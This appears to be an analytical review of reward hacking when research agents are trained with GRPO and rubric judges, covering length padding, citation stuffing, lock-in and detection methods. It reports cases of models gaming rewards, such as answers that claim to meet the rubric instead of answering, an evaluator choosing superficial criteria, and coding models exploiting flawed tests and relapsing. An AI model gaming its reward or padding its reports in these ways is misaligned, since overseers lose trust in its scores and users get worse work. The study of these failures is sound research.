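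Another cause is the training method. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO's original formula averages the update over the tokens in each response. If a bad answer has an advantage of −1 and is 500 tokens long, each token gets a push of −1/500. At 2,000 tokens, the push is −1/2,000, four times weaker. Training therefore discourages long bad answers less than short ones.

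Among good answers, this bias favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger positive push. The bias could explain why long answers that score badly are slow to disappear, but not why a model learns padding that earns rubric points, since answers with such padding tend to have positive advantages.

Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues' corrected version of GRPO, removes the division by length and by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In their mathematics experiments, it stopped incorrect answers from growing longer while maintaining reasoning performance.

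Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is usually small in GRPO, because good and bad responses roughly balance, but larger in GSPO, a related method.

### Rewarding brevity without rewarding bad answers

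A reward bonus for short answers is an obvious way to control length, but under GRPO, giving one answer a bonus lowers the advantage of the others. A hypothetical bonus might be 0.10 for answers under 500 words.

| Answer | Words | Quality score | Above or below average | Score with bonus | Above or below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 0.60 | +0.06 | 0.60 | +0.01 |
| B | 800 | 0.56 | +0.02 | 0.56 | −0.03 |
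| C | 300 | 0.50 | −0.04 | 0.60 | +0.01 |
| D | 300 | 0.50 | −0.04 | 0.60 | +0.01 |

B's score hasn't changed, but training now discourages B and reinforces the two worst answers. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with GR³, an existing length-control method. GR³ reversed the sign of 18.6% of the advantages with scores from a rubric judge, but only 0.15% when the same scores were reduced to pass or fail. Rubric scores are vulnerable because answers in a group often differ only slightly in score.

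Their own method, QGLAS, calculates the advantages from quality alone and then adjusts them:

new advantage = quality advantage + λh

Here h is above zero only for answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average positive-advantage answer. The shorter the answer, the larger h is, up to a limit. The factor λ is larger when the good answers are close in quality and smaller when one is clearly better. In the example, only A and B have positive advantages, and their average length is 1,000 words. B gets a bonus for being shorter, A keeps its original advantage, and the advantages of C and D remain negative. So quality determines whether training encourages or discourages an answer, and length affects only how strongly it encourages a good one.

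Weng and colleagues trained two models on instruction following, writing and decision support. QGLAS shortened responses by about 32% compared with training on quality alone, and kept 102.0% of the improvement in benchmark scores for one model and 98.4% for the other. GR³ and another method kept 68% to 76% of the improvement at similar lengths. When a rubric judge provided the reward, QGLAS shortened responses by 28% and kept 99.4% of the improvement.

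These lengths include the models' hidden reasoning, so the figures don't show how much shorter the answers themselves became. QGLAS also depends on an accurate quality score. In the ten-criterion example, a padded report scoring 0.58 would be above average and an unpadded one scoring 0.40 would be below it, so the unpadded report would get no bonus for brevity. The method could favor the shorter of two padded reports, but it can't correct a rubric that gives points for padding.

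### When a longer report is a better one

Rubric scores do not always rise with length. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relationship between length and average quality score in 800 research reports, written by 16 systems on 50 expert-level tasks. The linear correlation was −0.02. The rank correlation was 0.10, which is statistically significant but small. Within individual tasks, the linear correlation was between −0.2 and 0.2 for 36 of the 50.

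This is good evidence that a long report doesn't automatically score well, but DEER's rubric differs from the additive ones above. It rates every report from 1 to 10 on the same 101 items, many of which concern quality, such as whether the introduction is clear and specific. Extra paragraphs can lower those ratings. More importantly, Han and colleagues compared finished reports from different systems and didn't train any of the systems on the rubric. Most ways of lengthening a report may earn no points, but reinforcement learning would favor the few that earn some.

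Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) offer weaker contrary evidence in *DeepResearch RewardBench*. In their test, judges pick the best of several research reports, and the rejected reports are sometimes longer than the chosen ones. However, they selected reports whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, so that length would not reveal the answer. Of the 52 wrong judgments they examined, they attributed only 7.7% to a preference for length or tidy structure. That share could be higher among reports that differ more in length.

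A more direct test is to change a report and grade it again. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *RubricAtlas*, using a financial research rubric they built from 3,079 professional reports. Removing content lowered the scores for the affected analyses, while padding did not detectably raise scores. The rubric requires complete analyses, such as a comparison with named competitors on the same measures, and an answer that substitutes an industry average gets no credit for that part. Padding is less likely to meet such a requirement by accident than one that only requires mentioning a topic. As with DEER, though, the study tested finished reports, not a model trained to find padding that raises scores.

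Added text can be useful coverage or padding, depending on what the reader asked for. A survey of the methods used to study a problem is more complete with a fifth method, so a model that omits it to save space gives a worse answer. In a reply to a worried parent, though, a fifth possible cause of fever may only delay the advice to see a doctor. One way to check is to delete the passages that earned the extra points and ask readers, or judges without the rubric, whether the report has lost anything useful.

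Another approach is to compare agents at similar lengths. *DRBench Pro* (2026) reran seven models on 24 professional research tasks with a target of 1,200 words. The reports still differed in how much relevant knowledge they covered, though some models changed places in the ranking, so some agents cover more for reasons other than length. *DRBench Pro* kept this as a secondary test because scores at a fixed length also depend on how well a model can compress its findings and choose what to leave out.

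## How an exploit becomes fixed during training

An exploit that raises one report's score does little harm by itself. The bigger problem is lock-in, in which training makes the exploit the normal way to answer, keeps reinforcing it, and penalizes or ignores better reports that don't use it. GRPO can produce lock-in even if the exploit gains only a few hundredths of a point, because of how it compares answers within a group.

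### One padded report among eight

Suppose an agent writes eight reports on the same question. Seven are plain and score 0.50. The eighth has extra paragraphs that readers don't need, but one of them happens to meet a criterion, and the report scores 0.60. The average is 0.5125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the padded report's advantage is:

(0.60 − 0.5125) ÷ 0.033 ≈ +2.65

Each plain report has an advantage of about −0.38. Some programs calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, and would get +2.47 and −0.35.

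The size of the lead doesn't affect the advantage. If the padded report scored 0.51, the standard deviation and the report's distance from the average would both be ten times smaller, so its advantage would still be +2.65.

Suppose the agent occasionally writes a better report that is short and well sourced but misses the criterion that padding happens to meet. This report scores 0.55, and its advantage depends on how the other seven reports score.

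| Padded reports (0.60) | Plain reports (0.50) | Advantage of the better report (0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | +2.65 |
| 3 | 4 | +0.13 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.13 |
| 7 | 0 | −2.65 |

The better report is the same in every row, but training strongly reinforces it while the agent still writes plainly and discourages it once most of the other reports are padded. The −2.65 in the last row is the largest penalty this formula can give a report in a group of eight.

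Real scores also vary for other reasons, including inconsistent marking, so a padded report would not win every time.

### Why a tiny lead can matter

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it treats a lead of 0.01 like a lead of 0.10. Some variants omit this step, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out. In Dr. GRPO, which is one of them, the padded report's advantage would be 0.0875 with a score of 0.60 and 0.00875 with a score of 0.51. Small exploits would spread more slowly, but the better report among seven padded ones would still have a negative advantage.

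*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a worst case in training a model to recommend products. The reward for a recommended item was the share of people who had named it. If one of 40 people had named the item and the group's other recommendations earned nothing, that one vote produced the same advantage as 40 votes would have. However, one of the models trained normally with the same division once the researchers controlled for length.

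The division can also cancel out the low weight a developer gives a side reward. This happened in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), where agents received a small extra reward for predicting what would come next. A citation bonus with a weight of 0.05 could likewise determine the whole update in groups where the rubric scores are tied.

The division also amplifies errors in the scores. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that updates for agents become noisier when the scores in a group are close together. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when the rewards were noisy, but made little difference when they were exact. Rubric scores from a language-model judge are probably closer to the noisy kind.

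### Plateau, saturation and lock-in

If all eight reports contain the same padding and score 0.60, the standard deviation of their scores is zero and, by convention, so is every advantage. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) calls this the vanishing-advantage problem, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the scores then have no effect on the model. If the developers use a KL penalty, only that penalty still changes the model. It pulls the model back toward a reference copy, which may pad less, so a plain report could reappear. But it would score below the seven padded reports, and training would discourage it again.

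A flat reward curve can therefore have several causes:

| State | Scores within a group | Effect on a better report without the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | They still differ, but the average has stopped rising | Training reinforces it if it scores higher |
| Saturation | They are all the same | It can only tie or lose if the others have full marks |
| Lock-in | Reports with the exploit score highest | Training discourages or ignores it |

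An ordinary plateau in reward may be harmless. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains agents that use search to write peer reviews and replies to them. Their rewards had nearly stopped rising by steps 700 to 800, and the paper's explanation is that the agents had learned most of what they could from the reward. Saturation can also be harmless, as with DR Tulu's format reward, but it becomes lock-in if the answers get full marks because of an exploit.

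Developers can address saturation by dropping criteria that no longer separate answers, but any criterion on which padded reports still beat plain ones will remain. To test for lock-in directly, a developer could take a group of reports from late in training, replace one with a report that readers prefer and that lacks the exploit, and calculate its advantage. None of the experiments below did this, so they show parts of the process but don't prove that a model was locked in.

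### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came close to showing lock-in, using models that answer health and science questions without searching. It compared two ways of preparing a model for GRPO training with a rubric.

The first method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained the smaller model on answers from a larger "teacher" model that could see the rubric and was told to maximize the score. In the second, on-policy distillation (OPD), the smaller model wrote its own answers without seeing the rubric. At each token, it learned to match the next-token probabilities of the teacher, which could see the rubric.

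After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, the SFT model often described an answer instead of giving one. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. The distilled model wrote out formulas and scored 0.648. The two models were trained separately, but if the distilled model's answer had been in a group with seven answers like the SFT model's, its advantage would have been negative.

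Wang, Shi and colleagues searched for phrases claiming that an answer was correct or met the rubric. They then had the same judge regrade the answers containing these phrases, this time with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone.

| Measure after 600 steps | SFT, then reinforcement learning | OPD, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with suspicious phrases | 75.2% | 1.7% |
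| Original score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

Most of the drop came from the new instructions. A program that checked the quotations lowered the SFT model's score only from 0.422 to 0.404. The judge could evidently recognize most of the empty claims but had not been told to look for them.

In 41.2% of the SFT model's groups, all eight answers originally received full marks on the rubric, so only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, could distinguish them. At least some of these full marks were undeserved, because the average score after regrading was below 0.412, the lowest it could have been if they were all deserved.

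The habit may have started before reinforcement learning. The teacher's answers could have included claims of compliance alongside real content, and the judge then rewarded the claims even without the content. Removing the instruction to maximize the score didn't solve the problem. In a separate run with a revised prompt, the model began to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and scored 30 out of 30. Regrading lowered that model's average from 0.677 to 0.362.

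Distillation seems to have prevented both habits, perhaps because the model never learned to reproduce a teacher's complete answers. But the phrase search could miss other exploits in the distilled model. The gap was much smaller in the paper's final comparison, where a different judge graded every answer under strict instructions. On science questions, the 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.829 with distillation and 0.815 with SFT, so the large drop at step 600 doesn't apply to every version of the SFT model.

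### What makes the loop stronger

GRPO can reinforce only the reports that the agent writes. If an agent pads 90% of its reports, about 57% of groups of eight contain at least one unpadded report. If it pads 99%, only about 8% do, and even fewer contain an unpadded report good enough to compete with the padded ones.

Earlier training can also narrow the range of answers. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' experiments, SFT left models with lower entropy, a measure of how varied their word choices are, and longer SFT led to earlier plateaus for one model. Training a model on more varied teacher answers raised its entropy but didn't improve its reward, which was 0.709 after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.711 without the change.

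Developers can help an exploit persist by using the training score to choose which version of a model to keep. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that kept earning more reward for desirable-looking behavior while its accuracy fell. Only a test on held-out questions revealed the decline. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would have favored the exploit. The same risk exists in runs like those of Mahmoud and colleagues, where the exploitation rate rose under a weak judge.

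Filtering training data with the same rubric can have a similar effect. Suppose 20 of 100 reports are padded and score 0.60, while the other 80 score 0.55 or less. A developer who keeps the 25 highest-scoring reports gets a training set in which 80% are padded. If the next model learns to imitate that set, it starts out padding its reports much more often than the first model did.

Training on high-scoring data may not bring much benefit. Wang, Shi and colleagues had a teacher write eight answers to each of 4,500 medical questions. They trained some models on the four answers the rubric judge scored highest and others on the four it scored lowest. The models trained on the highest-scoring answers had a small advantage at first, but average scores were similar after 300 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't test whether the filtering led to more reward hacking.

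### Training the writer and the judge together

If a fixed judge stops giving useful feedback, one solution might be to let the judge improve along with the agent. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, tried this with SCORE, a method in which one model acts as both evaluator and solver. The evaluator chooses which qualities to grade, such as factual support or coherence, and how to weight them. The solver searches and writes eight reports per question. The evaluator scores the reports using its own searches, and GRPO trains the solver on the scores.

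The evaluator is also trained with a reward, but there is no answer key for choosing good criteria. Zhu and colleagues therefore reward it when the reports written under its criteria reach similar conclusions, measured by the overlap in their wording. This may make the reports consistent, but eight reports with the same unsupported conclusion would also earn a high reward.

The evaluator seems to have exploited this. When Zhu and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the evaluator, the share of valid citations fell sharply. They explain that the evaluator learned to choose superficial criteria, which made the reports more alike and discouraged the careful use of outside sources that would have made the reports differ. The paper doesn't print these criteria, so this explanation is hard to check.

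The jointly trained model could also collapse. The reward hardly improved with three reports per question, and with ten, entropy suddenly dropped and training failed. Using more training questions also made entropy drop early, and the reward rose and then fell. Zhu and colleagues think the solver had found blind spots in the evaluator.

SCORE has several safeguards. Every five training steps, GPT-5.2, which is not being trained, reviews the training statistics and updates the evaluator's rules. It can require particular qualities, limit their weights and set a minimum number of searches. If the evaluator does too little checking, its score for that report becomes zero. Training also includes a KL penalty.

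Zhu and colleagues tested two models in two existing research-agent systems on DeepResearch Bench. Each cell gives the overall score, followed by the share of valid citations.

| Model and system | Before training | GRPO | DPO | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-deep-research | 27.0 / 22.6% | 23.4 / 28.6% | 26.1 / 28.0% | 30.1 / 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, open-deep-research | 31.9 / 11.8% | 32.7 / 16.1% | 33.9 / 13.8% | 34.4 / 19.4% |
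| Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-researcher | 28.9 / 38.2% | 17.0 / 0.0% | 33.6 / 34.5% | 33.9 / 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gpt-researcher | 32.0 / 36.1% | 30.0 / 51.6% | 35.9 / 30.8% | 35.9 / 66.2% |

SCORE had the highest overall score in all four settings, but in three of them it beat DPO by about half a point or less. Its advantage in citations was larger, although a citation passes the test even if the source supports only part of the claim. GPT-5.2, which set the evaluator's rules during training, also graded the benchmark. Readability fell in all four settings.

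Zhu and colleagues attribute the zero in the table mainly to a known failure in training models to use tools, in which correct reasoning becomes less likely over time, so the zero is not clear evidence of lock-in. They also say that SCORE itself still needs strict early stopping, so the safeguards have not made it safe to train indefinitely.

### Finding when an exploit begins

In most training runs, nobody knows exactly when an exploit began. Wang, Hao and colleagues could date the one in their experimental setup, CHERRL, because they had added a known bonus to the reward.

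At each training step, researchers measured the average gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the rewarded feature. They dated the start of an exploit to the step when both measures, averaged over five neighboring steps, exceeded chosen thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, used the most common starting step as their estimate, and reported the full range. For one exploit, the range was steps 91 to 95. For another, in which the model organized its answers into three parts, the range was steps 301 to 443 because this exploit developed gradually.

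In five of the six runs with hacking, the exploit spread quickly, and the rewarded feature became at least 40% more common in the 100 steps after hacking began. The exception was the three-part format, which the untrained model produced only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Extra sentences and citations are easy to write, so a research agent might learn to exploit them quickly too.

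A larger bonus made hacking start sooner but had less effect on how fast it spread. In the run that rewarded certain words in medical answers, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. The feature's share then took 18 to 29 steps to rise from 20% to 60%. This is roughly as expected if GRPO's division makes the size of a lead less important.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an AI agent to find where the exploit began in the training logs. It could read the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but had no information about the bonus. It compared answers from different steps, formed a hypothesis about the exploit, and searched more closely around the steps where the exploit seemed to appear.

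The best version of the agent found hacking in all six runs, with a total dating error of 120 steps. The gradual three-part format accounted for 82 of those steps, though the agent's date for it fell within the reference range. A general coding agent also found all six, with total errors between 198 and 420 steps depending on the model it used. A simpler monitor that judged each sampled step separately missed three of the six, whether or not it was given the scores.

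These results may not carry over to research agents. The detectors were tested only on runs with hacking, so their false alarm rate is unknown. Each run also had a single exploit that was visible in the answer's text. Detecting useless citations would require opening the sources and comparing them with the claims.

### Can a model escape with more training?

More training with the same reward may change little. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), extending training on easy coding tasks from 400 to 800 steps left both the hacking rate and performance almost unchanged. *Chart-RVR* (2025) describes a worse outcome, in which models rewarded for longer reasoning about charts sometimes padded it with line breaks or other useless text, and training could collapse permanently.

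An exploit does not always become fixed, however. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulated training with a faulty checker and varied only which answers the checker rejected. Although every simulation began with the same share of hacked answers, correctness declined in one and kept improving in another.

Models can also abandon an exploit and return to it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that models switched from hacking to solving problems honestly, then relapsed when honest solutions earned too little reward. On easier problems, one of two models did not relapse. The relapse came sooner when the researchers limited how many correct answers could count toward each update. An agent that seldom finds good evidence might also be more likely to return to padding, because its honest work would earn too little reward.

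The clearest evidence on changing the reward comes from coding. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a model using software tests with known gaps. Once 40% of its solutions were hacks, they switched to complete tests, and the hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. When they brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, the rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

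The model had stopped using the exploits, but when asked about flawed solutions, it could still explain about as often as before why the faulty tests would accept them. Closing only some of the gaps was less effective. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three, between 85% and 91% of the remaining hacks used the one still open. A research agent might similarly move from padding to useless citations if developers penalized only length.

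The recovery may also have been easier because 60% of the model's solutions were not hacks when the tests changed. If a corrected rubric takes 0.20 points from each of the eight padded reports in the example, they all fall from 0.60 to 0.40. The standard deviation is still zero, so GRPO learns nothing from the correction. At least one report would need to have less padding for GRPO to reinforce it. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before padding became a habit would produce more such reports, if the developers can tell when that was.

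## What has been seen in trained research agents

Most of the exploits described so far appeared in models that answered from memory or from passages they were given. Agents that search and write long reports cost far more to train, and few developers publish what happened during training. Direct evidence of citation stuffing or length padding in such an agent would show that its training score rose along with the number of citations or the length of its reports, while the reports did no better on a check not used in training. It would also include a comparison run with a different reward. Other evidence is indirect, though some of it is still quite valuable.

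### Where DR Tulu's gains came from

DR Tulu has the fullest public record. Shao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning for 4,000 steps over 70 days, and it went through its roughly 9,000 training questions about 14 times. That is plenty of opportunity to learn what a judge likes. These are its scores on four outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Step 1,000 | Step 4,000 |
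|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 72.3 | 85.8 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 39.0 | 40.1 | 45.4 |

The first 1,000 training steps raised DR Tulu's score on ScholarQA by 13.5 points and its scores on the other benchmarks by only 1.1 to 4.1. ScholarQA is the benchmark of scientific questions that measures citation precision and recall, and those two measures account for 11.3 of the 16 points the agent gained on it over the whole run. The citation reward was active for the first 650 steps, so the agent seems to have learned early what increased that reward. This would happen whether it was citing honestly or gaming the reward.

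After step 1,000 the pattern reversed. ScholarQA rose by another 2.5 points, while the other three rose by 5.3 to 10.6. Citation gaming can't easily explain those later gains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a medical model can meet more of HealthBench's criteria while giving worse answers, so padding might explain some of the rise on that benchmark.

Two other results count against padding as the main explanation. On DeepResearch Bench, readability rose from 39.5 to 42.4, although it improved less than comprehensiveness, depth or instruction following. On ScholarQA, answer precision, a measure of relevance, rose from 91.0 to 98.8. Off-topic filler should have lowered both scores, but repetition that stays on topic might not lower a relevance score.

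DR Tulu also got better at short factual questions, which were not part of its reinforcement learning. Its average accuracy on three sets of these questions rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, apparently by step 1,000. Extra text and citations help little when a grader compares the answer with a known one, so this gain probably reflects better searching or reasoning.

Shao and colleagues also repeated the first 1,000 training steps with a much weaker judge. Qwen3-8B, the small model that DR Tulu itself started from, wrote the new criteria and graded the reports. The resulting agent averaged 58.3 across the four benchmarks, only 1.3 points below the agent trained with GPT judges. However, nearly all of its improvement came from ScholarQA, where its score rose by 13.0 points, while the other three scores rose by 1.6, 0.7 and 0.1. Training with the weak judge evidently taught the agent to cite in a way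 that satisfied a different grader, but not much else. The run stopped at 1,000 steps, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have started to exploit the weak judge later, as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model did.

### The run with the highest reward

The best evidence of reward hacking in the DR Tulu work comes from a comparison run in which Shao and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and began reinforcement learning with plain Qwen3-8B. This run, which did not become the final model, reached a higher training reward than the usual one but did far worse on the benchmarks and made many more tool calls.

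The starting model has also been suggested as a contributing cause, along with a mismatch with the benchmarks and possible hacks of the training judge. If a weak model writes eight poor reports, the judge has little real quality to compare and may choose between them on superficial features, which GRPO would then reinforce.

All of this is plausible, but the two runs weren't graded on quite the same rubric, because some of DR Tulu's criteria change during training in response to the agent's own reports. A higher reward in one run could partly mean that its criteria were easier to meet. Shao and colleagues leave the question to future work. They don't report whether the high-reward run wrote longer reports or added useless citations, so the result is a warning sign of reward hacking in general but doesn't show whether the agent developed either habit.

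Within a single run, reward and benchmark scores usually rose together, which is reassuring about the run as a whole. Smaller exploits could still have occurred, since Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model also improved at first while exploiting its weak judge.

### Turning the citation reward off and on

Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after step 650 because it had stopped rising and the many calls to the judge were slowing training. To see whether this did any harm, they continued the run from step 650 to step 1,300 both with and without the reward. The version with the reward averaged 60.6 on the four benchmarks, and the version without it averaged 61.2.

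That difference is too small to mean much, because the final model's HealthBench score moved from 52.8 to 54.0 when it was merely retested with the same browsing tool. On ScholarQA, which checks citations, the agent's overall score was 86.4 with the separate reward for citing and 86.7 without it. The score therefore held up for 650 steps without that reward.

At step 3,350, the researchers switched the reward back on because citation performance had dropped, though they don't report how large the drop was or when it began. The drop counts against one kind of lock-in, in which the rubric score alone would have kept the agent citing just as well. But it is consistent with two quite different explanations of what the agent was doing while the reward was off.

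In the first explanation, the agent gradually cited less, because finding and attaching sources takes effort and no longer earned a separate reward. In the second, which would be citation stuffing, it kept citing as often but chose sources that fit less carefully. The rubric judge couldn't have detected this, since its instructions contain only the question, the report and one criterion, not the retrieved snippets. A count of citations per report over those 2,700 steps, alongside the share that supported their claims, would distinguish the two explanations, but Shao and colleagues don't report such a count.

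The agent's final scores for citation precision (90.5) and recall (71.6) come from a benchmark run right after 650 more steps of training with the citation reward, so they show the agent at its best.

Another of Shao and colleagues' tests has 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, and one of its measures is the share of cited claims that the source supports. DR Tulu did substantially better on it than Qwen3-8B with the same search tools. However, if only a source's title is available, the grader is told to count the claim as supported as long as the title suggests that the paper is relevant. An agent could do well under this generous rule by citing pages for their titles, so the test can't rule out citing for show.

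### How much DR Tulu cites and writes

Counting citations is a simple way to look for stuffing. Shao and colleagues report the average length and number of citations for several systems' answers on ScholarQA. They don't state the unit of length, but the answers' lengths can still be compared across systems.

| System | Answer length | Citations | Citations per 1,000 units of length |
|---|---|---|---|
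| Ai2 ScholarQA | 2,090.5 | 61.2 | 29 |
| DR Tulu | 1,889.2 | 35.8 | 19 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6,445.1 | 79.6 | 12 |
| GPT-5 with search | 2,358.7 | 28.1 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 1,310.9 | 8.6 | 7 |

DR Tulu cites more densely than the three commercial systems, but less densely than Ai2 ScholarQA, which runs Claude Sonnet through a fixed sequence of steps. Ai2 ScholarQA also has higher citation precision (92.4) and recall (81.2), so an answer can cite densely and still support its claims well. DR Tulu may have learned to cite densely from Ai2 ScholarQA, because 1,000 of the worked examples it imitated were adapted from that system's answers. The table has no row for DR Tulu before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether that training added citations.

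The evidence on length is no clearer. In Shao and colleagues' training run, output length fell at first, slowly rose, and then fell again after thousands of steps. They suggest that the agent first dropped unsuccessful habits from the imitation stage, then explored new strategies, and finally trimmed its output to stay within the limits on tokens and tool calls.

This curve includes the text that the search tools returned. One search can return ten snippets, so an agent that searched less would appear to write less even if its reports were growing. The number of tool calls fell and rose in the same way, so changes in searching may explain part of the curve's shape. The limit of 16,384 tokens also makes the curve harder to interpret. An agent that would otherwise have padded its reports might stop when it risked being cut off, and the curve would look the same as for an agent that had learned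 to be concise.

An accident during training gives better evidence about the searches themselves. Soon after step 1,000, the team ran out of credit with its search provider, and for a while every search returned an error. The reward fell and the agent made more calls, apparently retrying the failed ones. The citation reward was off at the time, so at least part of the rubric score must have depended on what the searches found. If the agent had been searching only to earn a reward for searching, its reward should have fallen much less.

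### O-Researcher's longer responses

The clearest report of growing length comes from a phone maker's research group, the OPPO AI Agent Team, in *O-Researcher* (2026). Its agent splits a question into smaller ones, researches each and combines the answers into a report with references. After a stage of imitation, the team trained it with GRPO on this reward:

reward = 0.6 × quality + 0.2 × tool use + 0.2 × format

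A language model grades quality from the question and the report, averaging scores for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. The formula doesn't check whether cited pages support the report's claims, so a report could get the same reward with all its evidence removed, as long as it still read well.

The average response got steadily longer during training, which the team took as a sign that the agent was writing more detailed reports. That may well be right, but comprehensiveness is a quarter of the quality score, and a judge that can't see the sources may give credit for text that only looks thorough. "Response" may also mean the entire rollout, including the agent's reasoning and search queries, in which case more searching alone would make it longer.

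The agent did search more, and the number of pages it opened rose even faster. The team describes this as deeper evidence gathering, but the formula for tool use would have produced it anyway. It takes either the number of searches or the number of pages opened, whichever is lower. Calling that number N, the reward is 0 for fewer than two, −1 for more than eight, and otherwise:

tool use = (N − 2) ÷ 6

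If an agent searches ten times but opens only two pages, its score here is 0. Opening six more pages, useful or not, raises that score to 1, which adds 0.2 to the weighted sum, as much as raising the quality score by a third of its full range. An agent that searched more often than it opened pages could gain only by opening more pages, which would explain why the number of pages opened rose faster.

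Comparing reports written before and after reinforcement learning on the same questions could show whether the longer responses contain more detail or more padding. The team released both versions of the model, so outsiders could do this. It would mean splitting each report into separate claims, merging repeats, and checking the remaining claims against the cited pages. Suppose the earlier version writes 2,000 words with 30 distinct, supported claims, and the later one writes 4,000 words. If the later report has 60 such claims, the added length is real detail, but if it has 33, most of the added length is padding or unsupported claims.

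*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed and Banerjee, 2026) proposes four measures that would suit this comparison: how many of a report's claims can be traced to a source, how sound those links are, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much effort it takes to check. The last measure matters here because an agent that attaches five sources to every sentence might do well on the first and still waste the reader's time.

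Counting supported claims isn't enough, though, because an agent can also pad a report with true, well-sourced facts that are irrelevant to the question. Readers would still have to judge which of the extra claims help answer it.

### A reward that counts length and citations

*AgentCPM-Report* (AgentCPM Team, 2026) describes another agent, a small model that drafts a report, looks for thin sections, and divides them into subsections that it researches and writes in turn. It was trained first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on separate skills, and finally by reinforcement learning on the finished report. In the second stage, the reward for writing explicitly included both content length and the number of citations, along with judged quality, a penalty for unsupported claims, and a bonus for citing the same sources as a reference answer.

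The team doesn't explain how length and citations affected the score. A minimum length would do little harm, but a bonus that kept growing with length would directly reward padding. Either way, the reports came to be divided into much smaller parts.

| After this stage | Writing steps | Third-level subsections | DeepResearch Bench | DeepConsult average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 21.2 | 4.9 | 46.73 | 6.04 |
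| Separate skills | 36.9 | 16.5 | 48.81 | 6.06 |
| Finished report | 39.5 | 17.3 | 50.11 | 6.60 |

Nearly all of the new subsections appeared in the second stage, when the score on DeepResearch Bench rose by about two points but the average on DeepConsult, a set of business questions, hardly moved. In the third stage, few subsections were added, but the DeepConsult average rose clearly. The reason may be that much of the added structure was of little use to business readers. However, the team counted subsections only on DeepResearch Bench, so the DeepConsult reports may have grown differently.

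The agent's long reports may also have a cause other than the reward for length. In the second stage, the agent learned from a larger model's drafts when to stop adding subsections. The team made the larger model keep expanding its reports and marked the highest-scoring draft as the right place to stop. If the judge gave longer drafts higher scores, the agent would have learned to write long reports even without a reward for length.

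The team tested whether the extra depth improved the reports by making the trained agent expand its report a fixed number of times, from 0 to 15, and grading each result. Scores for comprehensiveness and insight rose by nearly six points as the reports got deeper, and overall quality levelled off at around nine expansions. This is better evidence than exists for most agents, because the same model wrote both the short and the long versions. It suggests that the early expansions improved the reports, at least by the judge's scores, and that the later ones added text for no measurable gain. The trained agent usually stopped after 6 to 15 expansions, so some of its reports kept growing after quality had levelled off.

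However, the grading has the same limitation as O-Researcher's. The team modelled its training checklists on DeepResearch Bench and then used that benchmark to measure depth, so a judge that scored coverage as insight would have made the same error in training and evaluation.

### Citation errors in finished systems

Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTRACE*, audited public deep-research systems and found that they can cite very thoroughly and still make many unsupported statements. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. An agent that stuffed citations would show the same pattern in its output.

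An agent that misread its sources would also produce these errors. The audit covers only finished systems, so it can't show whether a reward caused them. Comparing the same agent before and after reinforcement learning would help, but DR Tulu's table of citation counts doesn't include that comparison either.

In systems made of several agents, the error may start with an agent other than the one that writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) asks annotators to trace individual sentences back through the system by comparing them with the original plan, the research agents' notes, and a list of the web addresses those agents verified. The annotators then decide whether each sentence is faithful to that material and whether it cites the right source. The writer may, for instance, copy a fact correctly from the notes but attach the wrong reference. The annotation guidelines also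 warn that a sentence may be based only on a source's title. This tracing could show whether reinforcement learning had changed the final writer or only the notes it worked from.

### The nearest controlled case

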